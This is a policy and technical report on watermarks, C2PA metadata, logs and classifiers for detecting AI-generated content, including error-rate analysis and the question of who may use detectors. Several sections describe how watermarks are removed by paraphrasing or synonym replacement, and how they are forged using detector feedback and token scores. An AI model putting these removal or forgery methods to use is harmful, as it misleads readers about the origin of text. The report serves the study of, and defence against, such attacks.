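The second of these can matter more than the mathematics. Large services often use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The tokens that replace rejected drafts can lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. In Meta's test, Sander and colleagues found that SynthID-Text's detection rate on 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50% when replacements were handled in one common way. A provider should test the watermark on text from its live service,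 because tests on a laboratory copy of the model may overstate the detection rate.

Companies' comparisons of the schemes deserve some suspicion. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. In Meta's tests, TextSeal2 matched textGrain, and beat it under speculative decoding. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, ranks Mistral's own variant of Gumbel-max above all three. An independent test would help a regulator more than any of these comparisons.

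### Why mathematics and code carry little signal

A watermark depends on the model having a choice of what to write next, and some texts leave hardly any choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code that loops through a list and adds up its entries. After the first few characters, a programmer and a model would write the rest in almost the same way. The answer to "2 + 2 =" is similarly predictable, as is the rest of the title after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Changing the next token in these cases would introduce an error, but without a change there is nothing to detect.

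Even ordinary output leaves limited room for a watermark. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that in more than 90% of a model's choices, one token has a probability above 50%. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. Watermarks may therefore weaken as models improve, which would count against the 2023 argument that detection can keep up with progress only if the generator is built for it.

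Tokens for which the model had no real choice also dilute the evidence from the rest. Suppose that only 40 tokens in a 400-token proof are free choices among many equally good options. With a green list and δ = 2, about 35 of the 40 will be green, along with about half of the other 360, for a total of 215. That gives z = 1.5, which is too weak to identify the text as watermarked. Counting only the 40 free tokens would give z = 4.8. The detector has no record of which tokens were free, but it can estimate this by running a small language model over the text and giving more weight to the uncertain positions, as Sander and colleagues do in TextSeal. Running the model makes detection take more computation.

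A short factual answer has both problems, because it contains few tokens and most of them are forced. The EU rules happen to fit these limits fairly well. The Commission exempts source code, and the Code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking. A long mathematical proof is not exempt, although it may carry almost no watermark signal.

The same reasoning applies to edited text. When a student asks a chatbot to correct only the commas in an essay, the model copies nearly every word from the student. These copied words are nearly certain, so the watermark can attach only to the few corrections. The student is therefore much less likely to be accused of cheating than the provider's policy of marking everything suggests. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word, so an article that a person wrote in Polish and Claude put into English carries a full watermark, even though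 the Commission's guidelines do not require one.

### What a text watermark can prove

A positive result means a particular company's model probably produced some of the wording. Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, because the author may have used another company's model or a service that adds no mark.

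Within these limits, a watermark has an underappreciated advantage, which is that its false positives depend on the key and not on the writer's style. If the detector works as designed, a student writing in a second language is no more likely to be falsely flagged than anyone else. The provider can also calculate the risk of a false flag in advance, without collecting samples of every kind of human writing.

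Ordinary editing weakens the mark more than the number of changed words would suggest. The numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the tokens that follow. SynthID-Text uses the previous four tokens, so one change can affect five positions. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) keep both their own token and the four before it. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, swapping a quarter of the words for synonyms hid the mark in most passages, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Translation and thorough paraphrasing remove the mark, while light editing or copying and pasting usually does not. A scheme that used fewer previous tokens would withstand editing better, but its contexts would repeat more often, which causes other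 problems.

The provider does not have to store any conversations, and the mark need not identify anyone. Anthropic states that nobody can trace its watermark to a user, an organisation or a chat, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI mark. The companies chose these limits. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same kind of mark can identify the user who produced a text or carry a hidden message. A legislature that wants marks to be anonymous should therefore require it in law.

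One company's detector normally cannot read another's watermark, because each company has its own key and often its own algorithm. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* adds that nobody can independently confirm a provider's result, which matters if the result is used in a dispute. One partial solution, used in TextSeal2, is to combine two keys and publish one. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider keeps the other key to run a full test and catch people who tamper with the public signal.

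### Watermarks and signed metadata in files

Images and recordings have far more room for a watermark than text does. An image watermark makes slight changes across many pixels, and an audio watermark makes them across the sound wave. Because a file can be changed slightly in many ways without altering its meaning, the entropy problem that limits text watermarks hardly arises. A positive result shows that the provider's system generated or edited the content, but not who used the system or why.

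These marks survive renaming and the loss of metadata, and often survive a screenshot. The provider doesn't need to keep a copy of the file, and marking a picture takes little work compared with generating it. But OpenAI warns that compression, cropping, added noise and conversion to another format can degrade the marks, and that an audio clip may be too short to test. Reading a mark also requires the right detector. OpenAI's public checker covers only content from its own products, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes, even though its images carry a watermark developed by Google.

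Signed metadata is simpler. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use, the provider attaches a short note to the file saying which system made or processed it. The provider's software then computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the note and the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture or the note without signing it again, the check fails.

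A valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark because it proves that the holder of the signing key signed this exact file, whereas a watermark check gives only a probability. Any compatible tool, including a rival's, can check the signature with almost no computing power. Of all the methods, signing comes closest to the common detector that the 2023 group wanted. The note can also carry much more information than a watermark, such as the date and the editing history. This extra information is useful to a journalist but creates a privacy risk if the provider includes a name or an account number. Anthropic says its notes contain no identifying information.

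A metadata label is easy to lose. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the ordinary events that strip or break it. Many websites routinely discard metadata, so a label can disappear without anyone intending to deceive. As 樊 mentions, China's metadata labels have one advantage over a text watermark, which is that the label can stay in a file even if someone rewrites every sentence in it.

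### Logs and classifiers

A provider can detect its output without marking it by keeping a private log of what it generates and searching that log for matches. Krishna and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that compares meaning as well as wording, so it may still find a match after paraphrasing that would ruin a watermark.

A match can be very specific evidence, since the provider can produce the original passage and say when the model wrote it. The method does not depend on entropy, so it can cover code and mathematics. But if thousands of users have asked for a proof of the same theorem, a student who proves it unaided may well write something that matches the log. Such coincidences will become more common as the model writes more.

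Dathathri and colleagues, like the Code, object to logging on grounds of scale and privacy. Storage is probably the smaller difficulty. A service that wrote a billion 300-word answers a day would add about two terabytes daily, which a large company can afford. Searching hundreds of billions of entries for similar meaning costs more. Privacy is the most serious obstacle, because the log would contain medical questions, legal drafts and love letters. Letting users delete their conversations would also delete the evidence, but keeping everything would leave the provider with an archive that courts, governments and hackers will want. The search tool could also leak information, since a match reveals that some customer generated the passage. A rival would need access to the log to search it, and no provider is likely to grant that.

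Classifiers such as Pangram can detect AI text without a mark or a log. They can pick up signs such as frequent use of the word "quietly", an example Anthropic gives. Anyone can build a classifier, and a single one can cover every company's models, so classifiers have the widest reach of any method.

However, a classifier can show only that a text resembles machine writing. Its false positive rate comes from tests on samples of human writing and may not hold for people who write differently. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Editing can make machine writing harder to tell from human writing. Classifiers also have to be retrained for new models, which adds to their cost. The privacy risk is modest because the provider stores nothing, though a reader who uses an online service has to send it the text. Running a classifier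 usually takes more computing power than checking a watermark, and whoever does the checking pays for it.

### Combining methods

One reason to combine metadata with a watermark is that they fail under different conditions. A screenshot destroys C2PA metadata but may leave the watermark in the pixels. Heavy editing may destroy the watermark, but the metadata survives if each editing program signs its own changes. Metadata also carries more information than a watermark when it is present. OpenAI gives these reasons for using both in its images.

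For plain text, a classifier is the natural complement to a watermark, and Xiang Li suggests combining them as one direction for research. The gain depends on how the operator combines the results. Suppose a watermark test catches 80% of marked texts and a classifier catches 90%, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are unrelated. Flagging a text when either test is positive catches 98% but doubles the false positive rate to about 2%. Flagging it only when both are positive catches 72% and reduces the false positive rate to 0.01%. A school deciding whether to punish a student should want both tests to be positive, while a researcher estimating how much of the web is machine-written might accept either.

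Providers have mostly settled on watermarks for text. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude, and OpenAI has adopted textGrain for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU. Meta has released code for TextSeal and TextSeal2 that others can use.

Images and audio more often get two layers, metadata and a watermark. Since May 2026, OpenAI has applied both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It also uses both layers in audio. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that the voice-generation company ElevenLabs has adopted SynthID too. Anthropic attaches C2PA metadata to the image files that Claude produces. Its August 2026 announcement mentions no watermark for them, although Anthropic has signed the Code, which requires both layers for images.

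## Testing whether a detector is reliable

For now, the EU lets providers choose the test, but researchers mostly fix the false positive rate and then measure the detection rate. Many set the false positive rate at 1%, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission.

### A test to run before release

The tester first needs texts that certainly carry no mark from the new model. Writing that predates the model is the safest choice, but language changes, so the set should also include recent work of known origin, such as essays from supervised exams. If the detector is meant to recognise only one provider's mark, other companies' AI output belongs in the set too.

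The new model then writes on the same subjects, in the same languages and at the same lengths. Puccetti reports that marking techniques work much less well below 30 to 50 words, so testing samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens would show where a detector starts to fail. Testers should collect samples through every route and setting customers will use. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. A test at the default settings would miss this. An outside body should hold the test texts so the provider cannot tune its detector to them.

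The tester uses half of the human texts to set the threshold and the other half to check it. The limit on false positives should hold for each group of writers, because an average can hide a high rate for one group. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of native speakers' essays and 10.5% of non-native speakers' essays, and non-native speakers write one essay in twenty, the average is still 1%.

Confirming a low false positive rate requires many human-written texts. If a detector flags none of n such texts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1% therefore takes 300 texts with no false flags, a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000, and a rate below one in a million takes 3 million. Checking a 0.01% limit separately for each combination of the EU's 24 official languages, five subjects and four text lengths would require 14.4 million texts.

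Testing a watermark detector for false positives takes fewer human texts, because the tester can score each one with thousands of random keys, and each key gives a nearly independent trial. This checks the method, but the key in actual use still needs its own test, since a common phrase may happen to match it.

Next, the tester edits the model's texts and measures the detection rate again with the same threshold. Ordinary edits include replacing 5%, 10% or 25% of the words with synonyms, cutting a paragraph, and mixing the text with human writing. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists paraphrasing and translation among the common ways to fool a detector. The test should cover both one-way and round-trip translation. Someone also has to check that the edited texts still make sense, because a cheat can't use an essay that the attack has ruined. The human texts should go through the same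 translation software, because it might make them look machine-written to a classifier.

A high survival rate can also make a watermark easier to abuse. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving the watermark almost intact, and a detector may then attribute to a company a claim that its model never generated. Puccetti describes this as a trade-off, since watermarks that survive editing are open to such abuse, while unforgeable signatures are easy to remove. The tester should include such edits and report the results separately.

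Finally, the tester publishes the results for every language, subject and length, including those where the detector failed. Readers also need the number of texts behind each percentage, the threshold, the date and the version of the model. If a single figure were enough, a provider could report only the result for its easiest subject.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI has given the most detail. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports textGrain's results at a target false positive rate of 1%.

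| Passages | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before edits | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

The first two rows come from answers to psychology questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Such answers can be phrased in many ways, which makes detection easier. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* notes that detection is much worse for mathematics and cooking recipes. Rijo found no percentages for mathematics in the text of OpenAI's page, only a chart, and no figures for its comparison with SynthID-Text.

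Even on this material, the detector misses one passage in five at 200 tokens, the shortest length the Code requires signatories to watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Outside checks have hardly begun. Two researchers working with OpenAI, John Thickstun at Cornell and Dominik Macko at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, told Desmarais that they had only just gained access. Macko's team plans to vary the subject, language and length of the text, comparisons mostly missing from OpenAI's published figures.

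Google has published its method in full, so anyone can download the SynthID-Text code and measure error rates on an openly available model, as Meta's researchers did. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reports Google's claim that the technique works on as few as three sentences and across languages, but is weaker on edited text. The paper by Dathathri and colleagues measured detection rates on smaller open models. Its large trial on Gemini measured whether users liked the answers, so the paper gives schools no error rate for text from the live Gemini service.

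Anthropic has described its watermark's weaknesses in some detail but has not published error rates. Ars Technica asked the company in August for any tests of false positives and false negatives, but Anthropic's statement did not address the question, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). The company's support page still gives no error rates. Results for SynthID-Text, the basis for Anthropic's watermark, are a poor substitute because Claude's next-word predictions may be more or less certain than those of the models Google tested.

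### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of texts that carry the mark as well as on the detector's false positive rate, so a false positive rate of 1% does not make a flag 99% certain.

Suppose a college checks 10,000 essays with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate. If a tenth of the essays are marked, the detector correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 marked essays and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only one essay in a hundred is marked, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 99, so about 45% of its flags are correct.

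In general, if a share π of texts is marked, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the probability that a flag is right is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Editing makes a flag less reliable, because it lowers the detection rate d without changing the false positive rate f. At the 17% detection rate that OpenAI measured after heavy synonym replacement, a flag is right 65% of the time if 10% of texts are marked, and 15% of the time if 1% are.

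The share π includes only texts with this provider's watermark. If a third of a class uses AI but most of those students use a rival's chatbot or a model with no watermark, π could still be 1%. A flag from a small provider's detector is therefore less trustworthy than one from the market leader's when both detectors have the same error rates.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more trustworthy, but OpenAI has not published how many more marked passages the detector would then miss. One can estimate this number by assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves with the same spread.

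| False positive rate | Detection at 200 tokens | Detection at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (OpenAI's figures) | 80% | 95% |
| 0.01% (estimate) | 29% | 60% |
| One in a million (estimate) | 6% | 22% |

These estimates are rough, but they show how much detection is lost on short text when the false positive rate is kept low. A company should therefore publish results at several thresholds. A regulator who saw only the first row might set a limit of 0.01% and expect to keep most of the detection rate.

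Detectors are more reliable on longer texts, and a provider can use the extra evidence either to detect more AI-written text or to reduce false positives. OpenAI holds the false positive rate at 1% and lets the detection rate rise. Li Chen and Kim describe their own watermark in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They keep the score threshold fixed, so the false positive rate falls exponentially as the text gets longer, and they calculate that it is below 0.011% at 100 words. Their approach suits uses in which a false accusation does more harm than a miss.

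### What a result shows about the author

A watermark cannot show how much of a text's wording came from the model. Anthropic points out that somebody may later cut up marked text or combine it with other material. If a journalist quotes three paragraphs of chatbot output in an article criticising the chatbot, the whole article might well test positive.

Reporting a result as "this person used AI" would therefore be misleading, as Simon Cole, a professor who studies forensic science, said in an interview for New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026). Cole thinks courts could still use watermark results if lawyers present them carefully and there is independent evidence that the detector is accurate. The accused may also want to repeat the test, which is difficult while companies restrict access to their detectors.

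A more accurate report might read "this passage matches Company X's watermark, and about one unmarked passage in a hundred would match as well". A teacher could then ask to see drafts and notes, which are better evidence of who did the thinking than any detector can provide.

A negative result is weak evidence unless the text is long and unedited. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a 400-token statement came from ChatGPT with the watermark on. If someone had then replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would catch the watermark 17% of the time, and a negative result would lower the probability to only 46%. If the statement were unedited and the detector caught the watermark 95% of the time, the same result would lower the probability to 5%. The editor usually doesn't know whether the text was edited.

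### Is reliable detection possible in the long run?

Some researchers have argued that no detector of AI text can stay reliable. The best-known argument is in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023), which measures the difference between machine and human text by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

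They prove that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 0.5. If TV is 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68. A related limit is easier to use in a regulation, which is that the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detection rate is 21%.

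The mathematics is sound, but the prediction that TV will shrink towards zero as models learn to imitate people is doubtful. The results of Desai and colleagues imply that TV was still close to 1 for the documents they tested in 2026. One likely reason is that companies train their chatbots to be helpful and consistent rather than to write like a randomly chosen person, which gives them a recognisable style.

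A watermark can also avoid the limit even if a model writes exactly like a human, because marked text still differs greatly from human text for someone with the key. An 80% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.79 between the two. Sadasivan and colleagues recognised that watermarks create this gap, but argued that paraphrasing software would close it. OpenAI's results on edited text suggest that the paraphrasing problem is the more serious half of their argument.

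Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small difference is enough if the detector has enough text. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of a person's, so that the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 for a single sentence. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector given one sentence catches about 1.2% of the model's sentences. A detector that counts the phrase across 400 independent sentences catches about 95% of the model's texts. The text required grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

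How much it helps to test more samples depends on who is checking. A platform can examine hundreds of posts from one account, but a teacher has only one essay and a patient has only one page of advice. The samples must also add new evidence and come from the same source. Four hundred copies of one sentence are no more useful than one copy, and machine text is harder to detect in an account that also posts human writing.

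Zhang and colleagues attacked watermarks in *Watermarks in the Sand*. Their attacker starts with a watermarked answer, makes a small random change, keeps the change if the answer is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice among all good answers. A detector with a low false positive rate flags very few such answers, so it probably won't flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key or a model as good as the one that wrote the answer.

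The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is as good as the original, and that small changes can reach the whole range of good answers in a reasonable number of steps. Puccetti uses the result as an example of why theory needs practical tests, because Harel-Canada and colleagues later tried the attack and found that watermarks often survived it. In their 2025 experiments, the changed texts kept traces of the original after hundreds of edits, and the software that judged quality made many mistakes. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% when people checked that the text was still good.

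This reply is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that one attack worked badly with the software of the time, and better models should be better at both judging and rewriting. Cheats don't need the attack anyway, since they can ask another chatbot for a complete rewrite. A text watermark can therefore be reliable against ordinary use and light editing, but not against a determined person with a second model. A legislature that demands more than this would be demanding something that nobody currently knows how to build.

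Some narrower results show room for improvement. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculate how much of the watermark must survive editing for any detector to find it. For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model gave the most likely word a probability of 90% at every step, their formulas imply that, leaving aside constant factors, about one position in ten must survive with textGrain, compared with one in thirty with Gumbel-max. They trace the difference to textGrain's fixed number of columns rather than its entropy budget, so a redesign might recover some of it. They also propose a test that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's detector but combines them differently, and prove that its miss rate falls faster as texts get longer. OpenAI could in principle adopt such a test without changing the watermark, so it would also work on text already in circulation.

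Short, unedited text leaves less room for improvement. Sander and colleagues found that, when the watermark is weak, TextSeal2 reaches on average 97% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio per token across 5,169 real next-word distributions.

### What error rates would justify use

A student who submits 40 essays over a degree and never uses AI has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 1% per essay. At 0.01%, the chance is 0.4%, or one student in 250. Brookings considers even a 1% rate unlikely to be good enough for education, and these numbers support that view. A limit of 0.01% seems reasonable if a flag triggers a formal inquiry, with no penalty based on the flag alone. Schools can set a limit this strict because essays are long. On the same bell-curve assumption, a detector would still catch an unedited AI essay of 1,000 tokens almost every time. A school could also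 check a second essay by the same student. With a watermark, a detector with a 1% false-flag rate should wrongly flag both essays only about once in 10,000 cases.

Newsrooms can tolerate more false flags because they check a few suspicious documents at a time and can phone the source before publishing. If a third of those documents are marked, a flag from a detector with a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate is right about 98% of the time. The greater danger is that an editor treats a negative result as proof that a leaked memo is genuine. A newsroom should know the detection rate after editing before it relies on the tool to judge whether a document is genuine.

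A platform filter needs by far the strictest limit on false flags. With ten million human-written posts a day, even a rate of one in a million would produce ten false flags daily. Puccetti mentions a rate below one in a million as a desirable target for high-traffic providers. By the estimates above, a filter that strict would catch only about 6% of marked posts at 200 tokens, and most posts are shorter. Testing accounts makes more sense than testing single posts. Twenty unedited 200-token posts from one account contain 4,000 tokens, enough to meet the one-in-a-million limit and still catch nearly every fully automated account.

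No single threshold suits the newsroom, the school and the platform, but at present the provider chooses one for everyone. OpenAI's 1% false-flag rate may be acceptable to a newsroom, but it is a hundred times too high for the school and ten thousand times too high for the platform. Whoever answers for the harm a false flag causes should choose the threshold. Editors can set their own because they bear much of the harm from a mistake. Students and platform users have no such control, so an education authority should set the threshold for schools and a regulator should set it for platforms.

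Providers would then have to offer more than a yes or no. Brookings favours tools that report a probability, to help users weigh the result in context. But cheats could use an exact score to edit a text until the number drops, and many readers would take a score of 0.9 to mean that a machine wrote 90% of the essay. A few fixed settings, each with published error rates, would avoid most of these problems.

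## Deciding who may use the detector

Knott and colleagues wanted any reader to be able to check a suspicious text for free. Three years later, the large providers have opened image and audio detectors to the public, but not text detectors. The EU's Code permits this for now, and California's law doesn't cover text.

### Where the largest providers stand

OpenAI switched on its text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU in November 2026, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, and it decides case by case who may use the detector. It admits only researchers and expert organisations, who it says "can help us evaluate reliability and responsible uses", in a statement quoted by Cybernews. HotNews.ro's *Peste 50% din conținutul nou de pe internet este generat de AI* reports that OpenAI plans to reconsider access as the technology improves, but has not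 promised a public text detector.

In August, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would release a free detection service for anyone to use, according to The Next Web. In early December the service was still in private preview. Anthropic accepts applications for access from regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers who must check their own Claude output. Its free Content Checker is open to everyone, but it reads only the signed metadata in files, so it can't check pasted text.

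Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 but offers the public no way to check for the watermark. Its downloadable SynthID-Text detector works only with models that people run themselves. Google's public portal, SynthID Detector, checks media other than text. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the company opened the portal to everyone after a trial with journalists and media professionals.

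| December 2026 | Text | Other media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Public checker for images and audio |
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Public checker for signed metadata in files |
| Google | No public tool for Gemini's text | Public checker for images, video and audio |

All three companies have signed the Code, which commits them to giving free access, without volume limits, to a list of organisations that includes schools and the media. Anthropic's list closely matches the Code's. OpenAI's description sounds narrower because it seems to cover organisations that offer to help evaluate the tool, and a school that wants to check essays is not offering that. If OpenAI turned such a school away, it would struggle to reconcile that with having signed the Code.

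### The case for restriction

The best reason to restrict a text detector is that people will use it to accuse each other. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports Google's figure of a million verification requests a day across its tools. If a text detector received as many requests, OpenAI's 1% false positive rate could produce thousands of false flags a day.

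A detector can do damage even when its results are correct. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, law professor Edwards (2026) describes fiction writers who fear that a watermark could make light use of Claude look like wholesale generation and hurt their reputations. She also worries that platforms will treat a watermark as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful, but cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which found that no major platform had yet started filtering content this way.

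This argument supports caution more than secrecy. A provider could set a stricter threshold for public use, or refuse to test short passages. People also accuse each other without a watermark detector. According to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*, suspicion of novelists, prize-winning writers and academics often starts with em-dashes, words like "delve", or a score from a commercial classifier. A watermark test would be fairer than judging a text by its em-dashes or vocabulary.

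The other reason to restrict access is that a detector helps attackers, both those who want to remove the mark and those who want to forge it. A forger adds the mark to text that the provider's model didn't generate, perhaps to blame the provider for a libel. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) warns that if a provider published its key, outsiders with a model good enough to pass for the original could work out how to add the mark and spread imitations. But a provider can answer queries without publishing its key, and the risk then depends heavily on how much each answer reveals.

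### What a public detector gives an attacker

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, measured that risk in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write watermarked answers of about 360 tokens to 1,000 questions, then tried to remove the watermark. They also tried to forge the watermark by adding it to answers that people had written. They set the detector's false positive rate at 0.1%.

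The attackers either had another model rephrase the whole text or replaced individual words. Some had no access to the detector, some could get a yes-or-no answer from it, and some could see a score for every token. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against a two-key version of Gumbel-max.

| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
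|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 6.2% | 48.3% |

Token scores and a precise score for the whole text are both too dangerous to publish. Even with only the overall score, an attacker can remove a word and work out its contribution from how much the score changes. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less. It hardly helped forgers, though it raised the success rate of rephrasing to avoid detection by about eleven percentage points, from an already high level. It mainly helps attackers see when they can stop rephrasing, which keeps the text a little closer to the original.

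A patient forger could also keep submitting new versions of a false statement until the detector flags one by mistake. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average at the 0.1% false-positive rate in these experiments, and about 100 at OpenAI's 1%. A stricter threshold therefore protects the provider from forgery as well as writers from false accusations.

Milis and colleagues also tested Meta's two-key design, in which the provider publishes only one key. The software marks each token with one of the two keys, chosen at random, so someone with only the public key can read about half of the mark.

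In text that nobody has tampered with, the two halves should be about equally strong. An attacker who relies on the public detector changes mainly the public half, and the provider can look for the imbalance. If token t scores s_pub,t under the public key and s_priv,t under the private one, the provider calculates

T = Σ (s_pub,t − s_priv,t).

A large positive T suggests forgery, and a large negative T suggests removal. To decide how large is suspicious, the provider flips the sign of each token's difference at random, adds up the differences again, and repeats the process many times. If almost none of these totals is as extreme as T, someone has probably tampered with the text.

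The test caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored it. Attackers who knew about it did better by stopping soon after the public detector's result changed. In their most successful attack, which edited 20% of the words, 99.9% of forgeries got past the public detector and 45% also got past the provider's private tests.

The researchers call the provider's added liability "real but bounded". That seems to understate the risk of forgery, since a newspaper reader would see only the public result and nearly every forgery would pass the public test. The public test is also weaker at detecting marked text. When attackers edited 20% of the words without access to any detector, it missed 62.5% of the marked texts, compared with 26.9% for the full test. On these results, a provider worried about forgery should offer a yes-or-no service before it publishes half a key.

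### The case for openness

The investor Bill Gurley objected in August that if only Anthropic can read its mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". His objection is strongest when the provider has a stake in the result, as when someone blames its chatbot for dangerous advice. With a public key, anyone could check a text for the mark without having to trust the provider. But as *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* points out, the provider could still sell unmarked text to favoured customers, and no detector would reveal it.

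If a detector is closed, outsiders also can't check the error rates its developer publishes, or measure them when the developer, like Anthropic, has published none. A writer who used Claude only to translate an article can't find out whether it will test positive before an editor with access runs the detector on it.

The people the duty was meant to serve have the least access to detectors. Mustafa Ocal, who researches AI detection at Florida International University, told FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?* that all the AI professors he knows, working together, could not find Claude's mark without Anthropic's scanner. Scott Aaronson, who devised Gumbel-max while at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI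 firms struggle to recognise their own creations*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Aaronson's scheme includes an interface that lets anyone check for the watermark.

The risk of attack is a weak reason to deny the public a text detector, because a yes-or-no answer adds little to what attackers can already do. The risk of false accusations is a better reason, but a strict threshold and a minimum text length would greatly reduce it. The detector would then miss many short or edited texts, and the provider would have to say so beside every negative result.

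### Limits on queries

Limiting how often each person can use a detector is the easiest compromise, because it doesn't require rivals to share anything. Google's portal has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. OpenAI limits use of its verification service for images and audio, and lets organisations apply to use it more. The Code encourages such limits as ordinary security practice.

Limits on the number of checks work better against some attacks than others. Suppose a text detector allowed ten checks a day. An attacker who edits a 360-token text one word at a time, checking after each change, might need 36 checks to alter a tenth of it. A forger who submits texts until one is falsely flagged would need about ten days at a 1% false positive rate. But an attacker who tries increasingly heavy rephrasings may need only about five checks, and anyone can get around a daily limit by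 opening more accounts.

A provider could also watch for someone submitting slight variations of one text, but privacy rules complicate this. The Code requires signatories to delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, according to PPC Land. Google keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. A text detector could perhaps keep a similar signature instead of a readable copy.

The same limits would stop an honest auditor. To confirm a false positive rate below 0.01%, an auditor would need to check 30,000 human-written texts, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. A public service with such limits therefore needs to offer researchers separate access.

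### Accredited users

Accreditation provides that route, and it lets a provider withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. Rivals could share a register of approved organisations without sharing any technology, so that a small newspaper would not have to apply separately to every AI company. An independent body should run the register, because a provider that chooses its own examiners may prefer friendly ones.

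An accredited organisation can also share results with people who have no access to the detector. The signed record that the Code requires includes a fingerprint of the submitted content, the name of the detection tool and the time. A fact-checker could publish this record, and readers could confirm that it was genuine and matched the text. They would still depend on the fact-checker to choose which texts to test.

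### A detector run by a regulator

The EU and California let providers run the detectors. A regulator could run them instead, if each provider gave it working detection software and the secret keys. Providers would not share these with each other. The main expense would probably be security and staff.

This would answer Gurley's objection most directly. The regulator could measure error rates, set one threshold for all companies and hear appeals from people who disputed a result. But a single theft could expose every company's keys, and providers would then have to replace them while texts marked with the old keys remained in circulation. A government could also use the detector to examine anonymous political writing, and if marks carried users' identities, it would become a surveillance tool. Providers could reduce the risk of theft by keeping their keys and answering the regulator's queries,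 but the regulator would then have to trust their answers.

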